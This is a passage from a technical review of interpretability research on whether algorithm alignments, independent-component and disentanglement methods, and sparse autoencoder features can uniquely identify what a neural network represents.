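Sutter and colleagues prove that Assumption 2 almost always holds for transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic, so it is more realistic than it may seem. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Alignments in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They compared selections of individual neurons, rotations, and *reversible networks*, which are nonlinear but invertible. They first tested a three-layer network that performed the numerical version of the paired comparison described above with over 99% accuracy. Rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which could suggest that the network no longer represents whether each pair matches. With nonlinear maps, the difference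 between layers disappeared. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50%.

No map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the activation vectors seem to contain the necessary information.

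They also tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one yes/no variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. But nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights.

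The results for the 410-million-parameter model during training show how much the map contributes. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex map gave near-perfect IIA from the start. Simpler nonlinear maps reached perfect alignment later in training. The accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's own performance.

The nonlinear map failed in a further test that used names absent from the training examples. This suggests that it had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read their order. The perfect alignment with untrained models is therefore less impressive, because it would probably have failed on new names too. The results on the comparison task are harder to dismiss, since those maps did work on new inputs.

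### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only rotations, and the Pythia results give this some support. But a rotation can separate variables only if the network stores them in linear subspaces, so the analyst has to assume part of what they want to find out. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map the *non-linear representation dilemma*, because a restricted map may miss variables that the network uses and an unrestricted one can find variables that it doesn't use. They recommend rotations if there is independent reason to expect linear representations, but they have no general rule for how complex a map may be.

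Rotations can also give misleading results. The illusion Makelov and colleagues describe can occur with a single direction. Sutter and colleagues note that a rotation sometimes gives a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation, too, can partly learn the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also shows that several algorithms can fit the same network.

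Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, since a sufficiently complex probe can learn a concept itself instead of finding it in the network. They responded by limiting what a probe could memorise or by reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Both approaches can also be applied to alignment maps. It is also easy to test a map on inputs that differ systematically from the training examples, such as new names or larger numbers, and to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If the map scores as well on the untrained network, the score is weak evidence about what the trained network has learned.

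### Closure between levels

Even with a well-chosen map, an analyst can ignore the neurons only if the details the variables leave out make no difference. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas et al., 2024) studies this condition for systems in general. Its main example is computer software, which a programmer can understand and change without tracking individual electrons.

A coarse description is *informationally closed* if the fine details don't help to predict its future. In the simplest case, this means

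P(next coarse state | coarse state, fine details) = P(next coarse state | coarse state).

It is *causally closed* if someone can control the system at the coarse level without knowing the fine details. The review *Emergence* (2025) summarises the main result, that these two conditions are equivalent. Both are stricter than a third, *computational closure*, which Rosas and colleagues define through an abstract machine that represents the process.

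In a network, layers can take the place of time steps. Suppose an analyst of the three-digit sum records only whether each number is odd or even. This description is closed, because the parities of S and c determine the parity of the total. Now suppose the analyst records only whether S is at least 10, and wants to know whether the total is at least 10. If c is 3, then S = 2 gives a total of 5 and S = 8 gives a total of 11. Both values of S count as "below 10", so the description isn't closed, and the effect of setting S to "below 10" depends on which value the intervention used. The bit in the network that finds the larger of two numbers fails for the same reason.

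Coarse variables can be closed and still depend on each other. The room temperatures in Simon's building are nearly closed after a few hours, so an analyst could ignore the cubicles. The analyst would still have to study the rooms together, because they exchange heat.

Closure can also depend on which interventions the analyst considers. Interchange interventions give each part a value it takes on some real input. Steering as strong as Mueller and colleagues' pushes parts well beyond those values, where details that made no difference to any swap could affect the output. A high IIA therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will predict the effects of strong steering.

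## Whether the decomposition is unique

Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps could make almost any algorithm fit a network, so a perfect score did not single out one algorithm. Other tests of separability can have the same defect. A decomposition is *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions determine it up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling the parts. Otherwise, two analysts can apply the same test to the same layer and find different features that both pass.

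### Independent sources

In the classic version of the problem, an observer receives only weighted sums of several independent sources, such as voices picked up by several microphones. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) tries to recover the sources by finding weighted combinations of these sums that are independent of each other.

This fails if the sources are Gaussian. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one, and rotate them by an angle θ:

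y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ,

y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. Since y₁ and y₂ are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. They are therefore independent at every angle, including 45 degrees, where each is an equal mixture of both sources.

Now suppose that each source is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After a 45-degree rotation, y₁ is zero exactly when y₂ is not, so the two share 1 bit of information even though they are uncorrelated. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep them independent, and those only swap the sources or flip their signs. Comon proved more generally in 1994 that if there are as many different mixtures as sources, ICA can recover the sources, up to order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. A single Gaussian source does no harm because the ambiguity arises only when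 a rotation mixes two or more Gaussian sources.

### Nonlinear mixtures

In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence is no longer enough to identify the sources if the mixing can be nonlinear. For example, two independent sources spread evenly between 0 and 1 can each be converted into a Gaussian variable by matching percentiles. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees keeps the variables independent, and converting each one back spreads it evenly between 0 and 1 again, but each now depends on both sources. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.18). The same steps work for any continuous sources, so non-Gaussian sources no longer make the decomposition unique.

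In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn a representation with a separate entry for each underlying factor of the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

One remedy is more informative data. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues showed that pairs of observations can be enough if the observations in each pair share some factors, even if nobody knows which. Many other results use interventions on the sources, or several *environments* in which the distribution of the sources changes while the mixing stays the same.

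Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define concepts geometrically so that they need fewer environments. Each basic concept is a direction a in the space of hidden variables z, and all inputs with the same value b of that concept satisfy a · z = b. An analyst starts with a general dataset and filters it to get others, for example by keeping only images of dark red objects. If the filter measures a concept with some noise, the filtered dataset has the distribution

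p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − a · z),

where p is the distribution in the general dataset and q is the distribution of the noise.

The general dataset and n + 1 filtered ones are typically enough to recover n concepts, up to their order, scale and zero point. With five concepts and 1,000 hidden variables, this makes 7 datasets, compared with 11 under an older proof technique and about 1,000 for methods that recover every hidden variable. However, everything outside the five concepts remains undetermined. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and requires, for any two concepts, a dataset filtered on the first but not the second. In small synthetic tests with two to four concepts, the recovered values had a mean correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

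Other results restrict the mixing function. Lachapelle and colleagues studied *additive decoders* in 2023, where

x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₙ(zₙ).

An image made by adding up one picture per object has this form, unless one object hides part of another. If the functions are nonlinear enough, the data determine which hidden variables belong to which object, even if the objects are statistically dependent.

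Linear functions would not be enough to make the decomposition unique, because mixtures of the hidden variables would also have additive effects. This limits what we can learn from Mueller and colleagues' steering experiments, where effects added almost perfectly. If the layers after the intervention responded almost linearly, the effects of two mixtures of the same features would have added equally well.

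In 2025, Brady and colleagues generalised the additive case with a principle they call *interaction asymmetry*: parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the frame and wheels of a bicycle constrain each other more than the bicycle constrains the tree behind it. They measure complexity by mixed derivatives. In the additive case, the second-order mixed derivatives between different concepts are zero. Their most general result allows second-order interactions between concepts but no third-order ones.

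An analyst of a language model can easily produce sentence pairs and filtered datasets. The assumptions about the mixing function are harder to check because the process that turns concepts into activations is unknown.

### Sparse codes from a known dictionary

SAEs rely on sparsity instead. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give a general argument for why this might work. They cite a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues that a network trained to classify its inputs can recover the hidden variables behind them up to a linear map. Only the linear map then remains to be undone, and sparsity makes that possible. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the two steps, because the theorem assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, and superposition means that there are fewer dimensions. The journal version, *A unifying framework from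 neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), keeps the same steps.

The second step has a simple guarantee if the dictionary is already known. Suppose that its directions have length one and maximum coherence μ, and that some activation vector has two different codes, each with at most k active features. Subtracting one code from the other leaves at most 2k nonzero strengths, whose directions add up to the zero vector. Let c be the largest of these strengths in absolute value. The dot product of the zero vector with that feature's direction consists of c plus at most 2k − 1 other terms, each no larger than μ|c|. These terms can cancel c only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1. The code is therefore unique if

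k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

| Dictionary | Maximum coherence μ | Active features with guaranteed uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest conceivable overlap, 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions | 0.0205 | 24 |
| Illustrative value | 0.1 | 5 |
| Random directions, same size as the first row | about 0.13 | 4 |
| Any dictionary with one pair at 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first row uses the minimum coherence set by the Welch bound. Real SAEs have much higher coherence and often have 20 or more features active, so the guarantee rarely applies to them.

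Their codes may still be unique, because the bound has to hold for every combination of features at every strength, and one similar pair, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", determines the result for the whole dictionary. Typical codes need far fewer dimensions. According to the compressed-sensing estimate that Klindt and colleagues use, K active features out of N are recoverable with high probability if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). For 20 active features out of 65,536, K log(N/K) is about 160, so 2,304 dimensions would be enough unless the constant were above 14.

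The guarantee is also optimistic in assuming that the activation vector is exactly a sum of k dictionary directions and that the analyst knows those directions, which an SAE has to learn.

### Feature splitting

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution for an SAE in one extreme case. The features must be so rare that almost no input activates two at once, the SAE must have at least as many features as there are true ones, and no two true directions may have a positive dot product. The last condition is hard to satisfy because a space with d dimensions holds at most 2d such directions. In 2,304 dimensions, the limit is 4,608 features, far fewer than the 65,536 in the example above.

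When features do occur together, an SAE can reach its lowest loss by learning their combinations. Suppose that tense (A) and sentiment (B) are independent, each active half the time, and stored along orthogonal directions as h = A·u + B·v. They therefore pass the tests of independence, orthogonality and additivity. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the total strength of the active features. All three dictionaries below reconstruct h exactly, so their losses can differ only in this penalty.

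| Features in the dictionary | When each is active | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | A is on; B is on | 1.00 |
| u, v and (u + v)/√2 | only A is on; only B is on; both are on | 0.85 |
| Four directions out from the midpoint ½(u + v) | one for each combination of A and B | 0.71 |

In the last row, the SAE first subtracts the midpoint as a learned constant. The penalty favours this dictionary, which has no feature for tense or sentiment.

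Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary, given enough features, has one for every ray of data leading out from the learned constant. This is because, if two features are active on one input, a single feature that points straight at that input could reconstruct it with less total strength. Researchers see the start of this process in larger SAEs, where *feature splitting* breaks a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into features for its digits, its letters and its encoded plain text. By Dorrell's argument, splitting has no natural stopping point before each ray has its own feature, so a narrower feature need not be closer to what the network uses.

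### Feature absorption

*Feature absorption* is a similar change that doesn't need a larger dictionary. Suppose a network represents "dog" along p and adds an orthogonal direction c for labradors. With the features p and c, a labrador has a total strength of 2. Replacing c with (p + c)/√2 reduces the total to 1.41 without changing the reconstruction. But the "dog" feature is now active for every dog except labradors, so ablating it to make the model ignore dogs would not affect labradors.

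Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in real SAEs in 2024. For example, a feature for words starting with S did not activate on "short", which had its own feature.

Dorrell derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, and features like "dog" and "labrador" fail it. The condition applies to each pair of features and uses the second feature's strength, shifted to average zero and scaled so that "off" is −1. When the first feature is off, the range of this rescaled strength must include −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two features. For independent on/off features that are each on at most half the time, the range includes everything from −1 to 1, so any angle is allowed. But a labrador feature is always off when "dog" is off, so its rescaled strength can only be −1. θ then has to be zero, which would make the two features identical.

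This condition concerns an idealised SAE with a penalty on total strength. Dorrell tested it on a real SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on text like that used in training. On French, German and code, some pairs violated it. On French Wikipedia, for instance, a feature for French loan words was active so widely that it was active every time a feature for "as" and "like" was.

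The SAE therefore seems to fit its training text in the way the penalty requires. An SAE of this kind would be unlikely to keep a broad "dog" feature that includes labradors even if the network had such a representation, so the feature's absence from the dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks one.

### Different training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose report that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation strength were more consistent than Top-K SAEs.

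Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign. They prove that stable directions do not guarantee stable codes. For example, when both variables are on in the three-feature dictionary above, one encoder can use u and v while another uses (u + v)/√2, and both reconstruct the vector perfectly.

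Their positive theorem replaces the coherence guarantee with a condition on combinations that actually occur. For the features active on any two inputs taken together, the dictionary D must roughly preserve the length of every code z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

If the reconstruction error is also small and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, two runs must nearly agree. The features "Monday" and "Tuesday" are never active on the same word, so they have no effective interference, but they still matter here because telling two inputs apart requires telling their features apart.

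Nelson and colleagues changed the standard Top-K SAE in three steps. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for violating the length condition, and gave the encoder five rounds of computation instead of one. They trained every version on synthetic vectors built from 4,096 known directions, and on activations from Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 4,096 features and kept 40 active. The table compares runs by the average cosine between matched directions and by the overlap between their sets of active features. The overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

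| SAE | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active features | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With length penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With longer encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical input. Allowing negative strengths raises the number shared to about 31. One reason may be that an SAE limited to positive strengths needs two opposite features for a variable that can be positive or negative.

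The full method solves the synthetic problem almost perfectly but makes Pythia's features less stable. It also gives the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so lower error alone evidently doesn't make separate runs learn more similar features. The synthetic vectors are sums of 40 directions from a fixed list, but Pythia's activations may not be built this way, in which case there is no true dictionary for the runs to find.

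Even on synthetic data, researchers disagree about where SAEs go wrong. Nelson and colleagues found that a standard search algorithm could recover good codes from a dictionary whose own encoder did badly, which suggests the encoder is at fault. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that the dictionary was the problem. Given the true dictionary, a similar algorithm recovered the hidden variables well at every scale tested, but it didn't help with a dictionary learned by an SAE, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong.

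Disagreement between runs isn't always a serious problem. In Engels and colleagues' toy circle, the SAE's directions pointed at arbitrary places around the ring, so two runs could disagree about every direction and still agree on the plane containing the circle. Runs could also agree without separating the underlying concepts. For example, a dictionary with one feature for each combination of tense and sentiment could come out the same in every run. Nelson and colleagues treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for finding the true features.

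### Learning from differences

Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn from the difference between two activation vectors, so they need few concepts to change between inputs rather than few to be active in each input. Half of all sentences may be in the past tense, which makes tense a poor fit for an ordinary SAE, but an edited sentence may differ from the original in only one or two concepts. In the model h = A·u + B·v, the activations of two sentences that differ only in tense differ by u or −u, regardless of the sentences' sentiment or how strongly tense and sentiment are correlated.

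Joshi and colleagues proved that SSAEs can identify concepts from pairs that differ in several unknown ways, so nobody has to label the changes. The proof assumes enough variety in which concepts change together. If tense and sentiment always changed at the same time, we couldn't use the pairs to find either direction alone.

Mueller and colleagues expected this guarantee to give SSAEs an advantage, but steering SSAE features was still unselective. The guarantee applies to recovering directions and doesn't cover what later layers do with them.

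In those experiments, simple classifiers could recover every concept from the SAE features, but most concepts were split across several features. This is consistent with identification up to a linear map, but not up to order and sign, which would require one feature per concept. Identification up to a linear map is enough for a probe, because it can combine features, but steering a single feature requires identification up to order and sign.

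### Several useful decompositions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller ones had missed, so the smaller lists were incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so not all the features in the larger list were basic.

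The second experiment is less conclusive than the first, because an SAE fitted to a set of directions is trained to express them as sparse sums whether or not the network builds "Einstein" from those parts. Still, the experiment shows that the same direction can be one unit in one dictionary and a combination of units in another, and the reconstruction gives no basis for choosing between them.

Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for basic units with other methods or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide activation space, rather than a complete list of what the model uses. A monitor for base64 text works best with one broad feature, while someone studying how a model predicts the next base64 character may need separate features for digits and letters.

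Choosing the most interpretable features doesn't remove the ambiguity. Klindt and colleagues propose using human interpretability to recognise the true features, assuming that mixtures of features are harder to understand. But they also give an example where the answer depends on context. In a list of "apple", "orange" and "android", the odd one out is "android" if the subject is fruit, and "orange" if the subject is operating systems.

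Accepting several decompositions restricts what an analyst can claim. The number of features found in a model, and whether any of them represents a given concept, may change with the dictionary size or random seed. A claim about a prediction or an intervention is easier to check, because the analyst can repeat the test with dictionaries of different sizes and from different runs, then report how often the result holds.
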